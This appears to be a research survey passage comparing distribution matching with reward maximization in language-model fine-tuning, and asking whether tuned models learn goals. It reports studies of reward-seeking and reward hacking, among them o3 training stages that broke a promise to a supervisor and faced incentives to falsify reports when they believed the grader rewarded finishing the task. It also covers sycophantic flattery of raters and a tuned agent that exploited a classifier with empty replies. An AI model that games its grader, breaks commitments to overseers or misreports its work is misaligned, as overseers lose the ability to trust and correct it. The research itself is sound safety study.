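In the main experiments, the total reward is a weighted average of this number and a reward for correctness. Kulkarni and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters. They used the two sets of mathematics problems described earlier, with solutions in five human languages, and added programming problems with solutions in five programming languages. One target gave all five categories equal shares, and the other excluded two categories and gave the remaining three equal shares.

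All four versions prevented the drift described earlier and came close to equal shares on mathematics. On the harder target, reverse KL came closest on all three sets of problems and had higher pass@1 than forward KL. It fitted best in five of six cases across both targets, although the differences on equal shares were sometimes too small to be reliable. In a simpler task where every listed option was correct, forward KL fitted best throughout.

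Kulkarni and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence against a general preference for forward KL. It does not contradict the Lean results, because Kruszewski and colleagues applied the divergence to distributions over whole proofs, which a network may be unable to match. Kulkarni and colleagues applied it to the shares of five categories, which a network can match in many ways. With so few categories, the ranking probably depends on how each reward behaves during training, especially alongside a reward for correctness, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

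Matching the target typically gave a pass@1 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than training on correctness alone, though usually well above the starting model's. Part of this loss comes from the target itself. The harder programming target excluded Python and C++, the model's strongest languages, so even a method that matched it perfectly would probably have lost accuracy.

The method can also lose a category it is supposed to keep. In some runs, a required language fell below 2% of answers. If all 16 answers in a group are in one language, they receive the same distributional reward, and subtracting the group average cancels it, so nothing pushes the model to bring back the missing languages.

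### Scale, baselines and replication

GFlowRL provides the widest range of model sizes. These are its average accuracies on the six mathematics benchmarks:

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.5% | 40.9% | 8.4 |
| 30 billion | 74.5% | 75.8% | 78.3% | 2.5 |
| 235 billion | 81.3% | 82.4% | 83.4% | 0.95 |

GFlowRL's lead over GRPO shrinks as models grow, but the two larger models started with much less room to improve. GFlowRL made about 13% fewer errors than GRPO at the smallest size, 10% fewer at the middle size and 5% fewer at the largest. At the largest size, it trained for only 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, so its lead might have grown with equal training. FlowRL failed to converge on either of the larger models.

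Stronger baselines also narrow the gap. At 7 billion parameters, FlowRL's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was about 235 points above GRPO's. At 14 billion, *GFlowRL* reports ratings of 2048 for its own method, 1936 for DeepCoder, a carefully tuned GRPO recipe, and 1904 for FlowRL. The original FlowRL thus scored below DeepCoder, but GFlowRL's higher rating suggests that some version of the method can compete with well-tuned reward maximization.

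Tests by other groups have not confirmed FlowRL's advantage. *Beyond Mode Collapse* reports that FlowRL scored 2.3 points below GRPO on mathematics and 0.5 points above it on optimization problems. Sinha and colleagues found that it recovered about as few valid hypotheses as GRPO. These groups were promoting their own methods and may have tuned FlowRL less carefully than its inventors did. The same concern applies to the GRPO baselines in every paper that introduces a rival to GRPO.

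The evidence is stronger for the problem these methods are meant to solve than for the methods' gains. Kruszewski and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding by He and colleagues that, on Lean problems, GRPO has a higher pass@1 than the base model but falls behind it as the number of attempts grows. No comparable independent replication yet supports the gains from α-divergences, GFlowRL or MaD-RL.

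## Whether a model tuned to match a distribution should be said to maximize anything

Some researchers prefer distribution matching for safety reasons, which benchmark scores don't capture. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that push some quantity as high as possible, and a model that only reproduces a given distribution doesn't seem to do that. Whether it does depends partly on what "maximize" means, and much of the question can be answered from the tuned distribution without looking inside the network.

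### The case that matching avoids a maximizing goal

In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a reward of 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. They note that maximizing this reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. The tuned model would then match the base model's distribution restricted to images with cats. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that training on human feedback generally works like this, and so produces a conditioned predictor rather than an agent. They treat the hypothesis as open, but think a KL penalty makes it more likely to hold, because maximizing reward with that penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference.

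A conditioned model of this kind still produces mediocre outputs. In the four-answer example with β = 1, the target gives A a probability of 27% although its reward is 0, and the average reward is 0.74 although 1.1 was achievable. Once the model matches the target, no answer scores higher than another under the objective. The penalized reward r(x) − β · log(p(x)/a(x)) is 0.628 for all four, because D's penalty cancels its higher reward.

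Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that matching is safer than taking the argmax, the single option with the highest score. Learned rewards contain errors, and an error is likely at their exact maximum. Matching tends to produce typical samples, which can look unlike the most probable one. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, and most sequences contain around ten tails. Millidge added that many catastrophic futures, such as a universe full of paperclips, have very low entropy, so an objective that favours entropy penalizes them. This second argument is weaker because a ruined world can have as much entropy as a flourishing one.

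Keeping the base model's proportions also keeps some of its mistakes, including its tendency to produce text that nobody would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that narrowing the distribution somewhat might even be desirable for a model meant to predict people.

### A decision-maker or a model of texts

One reader of Korbak's 2022 post asked whether his argument would still hold if the model queried a search engine or talked with people during tuning, since the reader thought developers would then want an optimal policy. Korbak replied that a policy in such a setting is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that collapse to the best action in each is arguably what one wants. He said the remaining disagreement was about whether one wants a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. Closeness to human writing may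 be only a means to an end for a decision-maker, but it may be valuable in itself for a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge.

Another reader compared forecasting the weather with finding the shortest path through a maze. A good forecast spreads its probability over several outcomes, but a route planner should give the shortest path rather than spread its answers over the ten shortest. Long tasks strengthen the case for a model that chooses the best action, as the route planner does. If a target distribution gives a destructive command a probability of 0.1% at each step, a model that matches it perfectly will issue the command at least once in about 63% of thousand-step runs.

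However, Korbak's question is about what developers want, and the same distribution can serve either purpose. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derived the tilted formula as a theory of choice. Their decision-maker starts with habitual probabilities for its options, gains something from each option, and incurs a penalty for the information processing needed to change the probabilities. An antelope fleeing a predator, for example, does badly if it works out every possible route first. If the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the old probabilities, the best new probabilities are proportional to the old ones multiplied by exponentiated gain. Ortega and Braun note that the result can describe either how someone acts or what someone believes. On the first reading, D's probability of 0.080 is how often a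 decision-maker with limited resources picks the best option.

### Any target is the optimum of some regularized objective

By the converse of the equivalence theorem, any target p that gives positive probability to the same texts as the base model a is the unique optimum of the KL-penalized objective for the reward β · log(p(x)/a(x)), plus any constant. This holds regardless of who chose the target or why. Even the untouched base model is the optimum for a reward that is the same for every text.

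*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) uses this identity in a widely used training method. The method starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It treats β · log(π(x)/a(x)) as the reward and adjusts π until these implicit rewards predict the choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that if a model's implicit reward is put back into the penalized objective, the optimum is that same model.

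In a film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), with PPO, which maximizes the penalized reward by reinforcement learning. DPO reached a higher reward at every level of divergence from the base model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The name of a training algorithm is therefore a poor guide to whether the resulting model maximizes reward.

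An implicit reward is easy to misread as a record of what the model is after. Suppose a developer chooses, for no reason connected with quality, a target that gives the four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With β = 1 and a constant of zero, the implied rewards depend on the starting point:

| Answer | Target p(x) | Implied reward, starting from the base model | Implied reward, starting from equal probabilities |
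|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.92 |

The two rankings are opposites, although the distribution is the same. The implied reward measures how far each answer's probability has moved from the chosen reference. With the base model as the reference, D has the highest reward because its probability has doubled, yet it is still the rarest answer. Under direct preference optimization, these rewards would imply a two-thirds chance that people prefer D to B, although the model gives B three times as often.

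Plain expected reward is a much stricter standard. It is linear in the probabilities, so a distribution spread over several texts can never be its only maximizer. The claim that a model maximizes a particular expected reward rules out most distributions, but almost any distribution maximizes some penalized reward.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to make the claim a matter of degree. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. For a single decision, their measure works as follows:

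1. Choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
2. Consider every policy that chooses options in proportion to exp(κ · utility), for any value of κ.
3. Find the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing that all options are equally likely, with accuracy measured as average log probability.

A mouse choosing between two directions scores ln 2, or 0.69, if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. Doubling the utility doesn't change these scores, because halving κ then gives the same policy.

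For the four answers and their original rewards, the measure gives 0.003 for the target with β = 1, 0.23 for the target with β = 0.1, and 1.39 for a policy that always answers D. These scores use equal probabilities as the baseline, which is odd for text because random strings of tokens are nonsense. With the base model as the baseline, the scores are 0.11, 0.77 and 3.00. With either baseline, the hypothesis that the model pursues r explains little about its behaviour at β = 1 and more as β falls.

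These scores also show that a model can choose randomly and still have a goal in this sense. But the measure requires a specified utility function or a limited class of them. If the utilities can be any four numbers, setting them to log p(x) fits every distribution perfectly, and every distribution except the uniform one gets a positive score.

### Scoring outputs, distributions and outcomes

An objective can score each output separately or score a property of the whole distribution, such as a 50% share of biographies about women. A developer can optimize a model for that share, and the finished model can meet it by sampling each biography independently, without adjusting its outputs toward the target.

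Suppose an editor then throws away half of the biographies of women. A model that matches the 50% target still writes half of its biographies about women, so women make up a third of those published. A system whose goal was a balanced publication would raise its own share of women to two thirds to compensate. Only the second system changes its outputs to bring about a result in the world.

Most of the worry is about that second kind of optimization. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) collects three reasons to fear very successful reward maximization. First, when resources are limited, maximizing a function of some features of the world can do arbitrary harm to the features it omits. Second, optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. Third, making high long-term reward nearly certain requires control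 over whatever might interrupt it, including people. All three reasons depend on actions with lasting effects, so they don't apply merely because a model scores highly on one isolated answer.

The pseudonymous writer porby makes a similar distinction in *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism*, calling a system "goal agnostic" if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the state of the external world. An ideal predictor may still maximize a utility function, but one about its own outputs, which it already controls completely, so it would gain nothing by acquiring resources or resisting interruption. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result, that their measure is always zero for a utility that the system's decisions cannot affect.

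Millidge's proposal falls on the other side of this line. It converts a reward into a desired distribution over future states of the world and has the agent act so that its predicted futures match that distribution. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo proposes thinking of an agent's goals as models of how it wants the world to be, of the same type as its model of how the world is. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, but it fits this case well, because a distribution over desired futures is a goal however spread out it is. Millidge also described the objective as equivalent to an argmax with an entropy bonus.

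Choosing at random among outcomes does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves versions of that tendency for optimal agents, agents that choose in proportion to exponentiated utility, and agents that accept any outcome that is good enough. In its example with three outcomes, the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that chooses by exponentiated utility ends up in a particular pair of outcomes with a probability above 99% in four of the six orders. Averaged over all six, it does so two thirds of the time, the same rate as choosing uniformly at random. The example therefore suggests that agents more often choose options that lead to more outcomes, but it gives no evidence of an additional drive for power.

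### When the target is nearly an argmax

The argument that matching is mild holds only when β is large enough. At β = 0.01, the tilted target gives D 99.96% of the probability, so a model that matches it perfectly behaves almost exactly like a maximizer. Hubinger and colleagues describe training without any penalty as an infinite update that treats the feedback as absolute truth, but calling the resulting model a conditioned predictor does not make its outputs milder.

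They recommend at least using a bounded reward, because this limits how far the update can go. But the limit is useful only at moderate β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one text against another by at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1, 22,000 for β = 0.1, and 10⁴³ for β = 0.01.

A developer can also condition on a moderate reward instead of favouring the highest. Hubinger and colleagues discuss decision transformers, which learn to generate outputs for a stated reward, so the user can ask for a particular level. In the four-answer example, asking for a reward of 1 gives B two thirds of the time and C one third, and never D. Asking for 1.1 gives only D, which is the argmax again. No answer has a reward of 2, so the network would have to extrapolate if asked for one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that careless users could easily make such requests,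 asking for far more capability than the network has.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that conditioning on high scores can fail in the same way as maximizing them. Suppose half of all texts have a true value of 1 and half a value of 0, and an error adds 100 to the score of one text in a hundred, regardless of its value. Among texts that score at least 1, the average true value is 0.99. Among texts that score at least 100, it is only 0.5, the same as for all texts, because only texts with the error score that high. The paper's general theorem is that if errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average value of the selected texts returns to the original average as the threshold rises. If errors have light tails and values have no upper limit, the average value can grow without bound.

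The reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* looked light-tailed. For instance, a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The paper cautions that errors in practice are probably not independent of value, and that future rewards may behave worse. Millidge's advice to avoid the exact optimum is therefore sound, but a developer has to follow it by choosing a moderate target, because matching an extreme one gives no protection.

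### Agents within the texts

A target distribution may also give most of its probability to texts in which an agent pursues a goal. A predictor of chess games, asked for the moves of a very strong player, will produce moves that win. porby accepts this, and accepts that someone could use the same predictor to generate the moves of something far more dangerous, but replies that the predictor resembles a goal-pursuing agent only when it is given such a prompt. With a different prompt, it writes a recipe instead. A machine built solely to avoid losing at chess might interfere with its opponent or its surroundings.

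On this view, a predictor is safe because its training data are broad. A predictor trained on one chess player might share that player's preferences about the board. As players of other games, then ordinary prose, computer programs and records of experiments are added, fewer preferences are common to all the training data. This is why porby denies that a model trained to predict one specific person in every situation would be goal agnostic.

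This defence suits a base model better than a tuned one. Fine-tuning often aims to make the model respond as the same character to nearly every prompt. If that character always pursues the same goal, a preference that depended on the prompt in the base model is, for practical purposes, unconditional in the target distribution. A model can match that distribution perfectly and still produce the outputs of an agent with a goal.

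Feedback also may not determine which character that is. Hubinger and colleagues observe that training for helpfulness could condition the model on "This is a very helpful AI", but also on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "The following text is helpful". Similarly, rewarding images for their beauty might select for beauty, for the rater's taste, or for a sycophant who wants the rater's approval.

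In the tilted formula, a, r and β fix the probability of every text for the prompts used in training. They leave uncertain what kind of author the model would be imitating, and so what it will produce on prompts that the reward never covered. Suppose that nine tenths of the base model's helpful answers imitate a sincere author and one tenth a pretender. If both kinds earn the same reward, the ratio stays at nine to one. If the pretender's answers each earn 0.1 more, perhaps because flattery pleases the raters, then at β = 0.01 they make up 99.96% of the helpful answers.

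Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have a specific property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. This makes the intended condition explicit, but it cannot distinguish between two authors whose outputs look the same to the judges.

### Acting over many steps

When a model's outputs are commands, purchases or messages, a distribution over outputs is also a distribution over their consequences. Cohen and colleagues study whether those consequences stay acceptable when the model is kept close to a base model. They assume that the base model imperfectly imitates people who can be trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes.

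A tuned model can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people it imitates, while the tuned model is far from those people. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, but the imitator and the tuned model each give it a probability of 1%. The tuned model's divergence from the imitator is zero and the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, but the tuned model's divergence from the people is infinite.

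Cohen and colleagues show how a policy that seeks reward can exploit this gap over a long run. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is a variant that agrees with it until some new kind of event occurs and pursues reward from then on.
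2. If the variant's program is only 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. No past data can count against the variant, because the event has never happened.
4. When the event occurs, a policy that pursues reward from then on therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

That limit covers the policy's entire future. Over 10,000 steps it averages 0.0014 nats per step, while reward can accumulate at every step. More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring.

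The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure. In their experiment, the base model Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and a tuned agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose imitating people with a system that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they could not test this because no practical version existed.

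A developer who knows that a model matches a distribution p knows how often each output will appear in the situations p covers. If p assigns probability to texts with unequal rewards, the developer can also conclude that the model does not maximize expected reward. To rule out that the model's outputs steer events towards some end, the developer would have to examine which texts p favours and what effects those texts have.

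## What the training objective reveals about the goals a model learns

Different computations can produce the same distribution over outputs. Suppose two networks both match the tilted distribution exactly on every training prompt. One computes which answer solves the user's problem, and the other computes which answer its grader will score highly. Both have zero divergence from the target and the same average reward, so the training objective does not favour either network under either description. They would behave differently only on prompts where the answer that solves the user's problem differs from the one the grader would score highly, and such prompts may not appear until after training.

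### Turner's argument and its scope

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. It argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. In the policy gradient, the reward r(x) only multiplies ∇log π(x), which sets the size of an update, and the network need not represent the reward.

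Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led to that action, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash. If it already cares about trash by then, it has a reason not to press the button.

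One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red objects. Another objection is based on theorems that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume far more exploration than is realistic, and an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

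In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning through a model of the world. He also wrote that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, now the usual case. He expected capable agents to value reward somewhat but not primarily.

The argument also applies to distribution matching, since Turner notes that a loss, too, only supplies updates. In a distributional policy gradient, P(x)/π(x) replaces r(x) and likewise only scales ∇log π(x). The choice between the two objectives therefore does not determine whether a model seeks reward, though it could still affect how goal-directed the model is. A commenter on a post by the pseudonymous writer gwern expected models trained by maximum likelihood on existing data to be less goal-directed than models trained repeatedly on their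 own reinforced samples. The commenter still expected some goal-directedness, because predicting an agent's text well requires simulating the agent.

### The case for expecting reward-seekers

In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first strategy over time. He thought limited exploration would lead to the second strategy only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave human feedback as an example of a mismatch, because a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

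Steve Byrnes answered that the order of events matters. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide, so the model could learn either goal or both. If it learns to pursue task completion and then becomes capable enough to understand its situation, it may avoid the experiences that would change its goal. Regularization could also preserve a policy that earns slightly less reward than the best one.

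Much therefore depends on how often and how early in training the reward diverges from the intended task. A KL penalty does not remove the incentive that Finnveden described. If an answer written for the rater gets 0.02 more reward than an equally good answer written for the user, the tilted target multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by 1.2 at β = 0.1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.01.

### Measuring reward-seeking

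Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning high reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A boat that spins in circles to collect points in a racing game is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that refrains from cheating on a coding test because it thinks the grader would notice is reward-seeking, although it behaves as intended.

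In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

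The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a change in style could not show whose preference the model was trying to satisfy.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, however, it slightly favoured the grader over the user for the version trained to please users, perhaps because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

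To make these test models, they told gpt-oss-120b to act for one party, kept the runs whose final action suited that party, removed the instruction from the model's written reasoning, and trained on the remaining text with supervised fine-tuning. This amounts to matching the distribution of a filtered set of samples, with no reward in the training loss. Different examples, trained with the same loss, produced one model that follows graders, one that follows users and one that follows company leadership.

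Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

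Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task.

| Stage of o3 training | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap also widened on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. A late-stage model can therefore behave honestly because it expects honesty to earn reward, and a test that rewards honesty would not reveal this.

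This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single run. The effect might instead arise because later models learn more from the documents, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none adequate. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear, so training on verifiable rewards does not always produce it.

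Neither experiment tests whether distribution matching and reward maximization lead to different goals. The o3 comparison varied the amount of reinforcement learning but not the KL penalty or the divergence, and the Olmo comparison likewise looked at a model before and after reinforcement learning. A direct test would train one copy of a base model towards a fixed target distribution and another for reward alone, bring both to the same accuracy, and then change their beliefs about the grader. No published study seems to have done this.

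### Why reward-seeking might spread

Researchers have begun to model how training favours some cognitive patterns over others. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) describes models in terms of computations whose influence on the model's actions can grow or shrink during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Turner raised this possibility in 2022, noting that many different tasks could all reinforce thinking about reward, while each task's specialized skills would be reinforced only by that task.

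To see how this could work, suppose a model trains on N kinds of task. On each kind, 10% of its answers come from a method specialized for that kind, 0.1% come from predicting the grader, and the rest fail. Both methods always succeed and earn the same reward. A separate adjustable number controls each specialized method, while one number shared by all the tasks controls grader prediction.

Under the ordinary policy gradient with no penalty, the number for a specialized method rises at a rate proportional to 0.1/N, because only one task in N uses it. The shared number for grader prediction rises at a rate proportional to 0.001, so it rises faster than the specialized numbers when N is above 100. If training continues until 99% of answers succeed, grader prediction produces less than 0.1% of the correct answers for N = 50 and more than 99% for N = 200.

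Halving the initial share of grader prediction doubles the number of tasks at which it takes over, so the boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports a boundary of roughly this shape in its own toy model. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the state of the model before reinforcement learning affects what the training amplifies.

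The choice between matching and maximizing matters in this example because the filtered distribution keeps correct answers in the base model's proportions. A model that matched it would use grader prediction for about 1% of its correct answers, however many kinds of task there were. This is an argument for distribution matching, with two limits. If grader prediction received more reward than the specialized methods, a tilted target would raise its share. A target also covers only text, including any written reasoning, so it does not constrain a model that predicts its grader without writing anything down.

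### When a small divergence allows a large error

Developers often keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model to limit the harm from a wrong reward. But the target, the tilted distribution, is defined using the reward r, so an error in r is also an error in the target, and matching the target more closely does not correct it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how badly this can go when large errors are not rare enough. Suppose the reward overrates a certain kind of text by t points, although such texts are really no better than average. A tuned model produces them in a share 10/t of its outputs and otherwise writes exactly as the base model does. Whatever the value of t, this adds about 10 points of false reward to the average. If the base model produces such texts with probability q, the divergence is

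KL(π‖a) = (10/t) · ln( (10/t)/q ) + (1 − 10/t) · ln( (1 − 10/t)/(1 − q) )

The result depends on how quickly q falls as the errors grow.

| Size of error, t | Share of outputs | KL if q = 1/t² | KL if q = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 9.99 |

If q falls as 1/t², the errors are heavy-tailed, and the model can gain 10 points of false reward with a divergence of only 0.011 nats. Even a penalty weight of β = 100 would subtract about one point. If q falls exponentially, the same false reward always requires a divergence of nearly 10 nats.

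Heavy-tailed rewards also undermine the equivalence between the two descriptions. The partition function Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's texts. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every β, so there is no tilted distribution to match. Real models have a maximum text length, so they can produce only finitely many texts and Z is finite. But the target could still put nearly all its probability on the most overrated texts.

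Policies with a high false reward and a small divergence exist, but training will not necessarily find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that reward and divergence would more likely both grow under a fixed penalty weight, which could leave room for real improvement. The paper is more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a set level, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If a model already gets much of its reward from a few overrated texts, making those texts more extreme raises the reward more than improving its ordinary answers does, and quality may fall to keep the divergence at that level.

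A bounded reward rules out this failure, but clipping has drawbacks when outcomes vary enormously. A trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Right-or-wrong rewards are already bounded, but a checker can pass wrong answers. If 20% of the base model's answers are correct and another 1% pass by mistake, the filtered target has one false pass in every 21 answers. Plain reward maximization does not constrain that proportion, so a model that produced only false passes would get the maximum reward.

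The team found light-tailed scores in ordinary samples, but those samples could have missed rare extremes, so they also searched for strings that the 7-billion-parameter reward model would greatly overrate. Using the best string they found in 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.026 and produce a divergence of 13.35 nats.

Light tails are not enough to make a reward safe, however. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that pushing hard against a learned reward eventually lowers true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that errors in those rewards depended on the text's real value, and it gives an example of how dependence can matter. Real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact except for texts with values between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come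 almost entirely from middling texts with lucky errors. However high the threshold, the average value of the selected texts settles at about 1, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it could grow without limit. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but high scores favour texts near the top of the noisy range.)

### Spending a KL budget

Cohen and colleagues tested a strict limit on how far a tuned copy of the language model Mixtral could diverge from the original. The tuned copy played a teacher, and the original wrote the student's replies. The reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each reply sounded. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but the penalty either stopped the teacher from learning or failed to restrain it once it found a high-reward strategy. They therefore built a network whose total divergence from the original model could not exceed a fixed limit,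 set at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to send empty replies, which tend to draw empty replies from the student, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, when silence was still unlikely under the original model. After several empty turns, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little further divergence. With 20 nats of divergence the teacher could establish this pattern firmly, but with 10 it succeeded only partly.

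Comparing the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's to the tuned model's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20. Even a limit of 10 nats allows a model to do every time what the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

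Other measures of closeness can be worse than KL divergence. If total variation sets the limit, provably only the actions with the highest expected reward become more probable, even when the base model is perfectly trustworthy. In the four-answer example, the optimum under a total variation limit of 0.1 moves 0.1 of the probability from A to D and leaves B and C unchanged. A finite KL(π‖a) at least guarantees that anything impossible under the base model stays impossible.

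That guarantee is useful only if the base model gives harmful actions a probability of zero, and an imitator that is uncertain about people's behaviour will not. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses give a destructive action probabilities of 2% and 0. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them to 1%, which a reward-seeking policy can exploit, while the cautious imitator gives the action zero. The cautious imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the people themselves. However, the system sometimes has to stop and ask, and ruling out anything people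 might never do could also exclude useful actions no person would have thought of.
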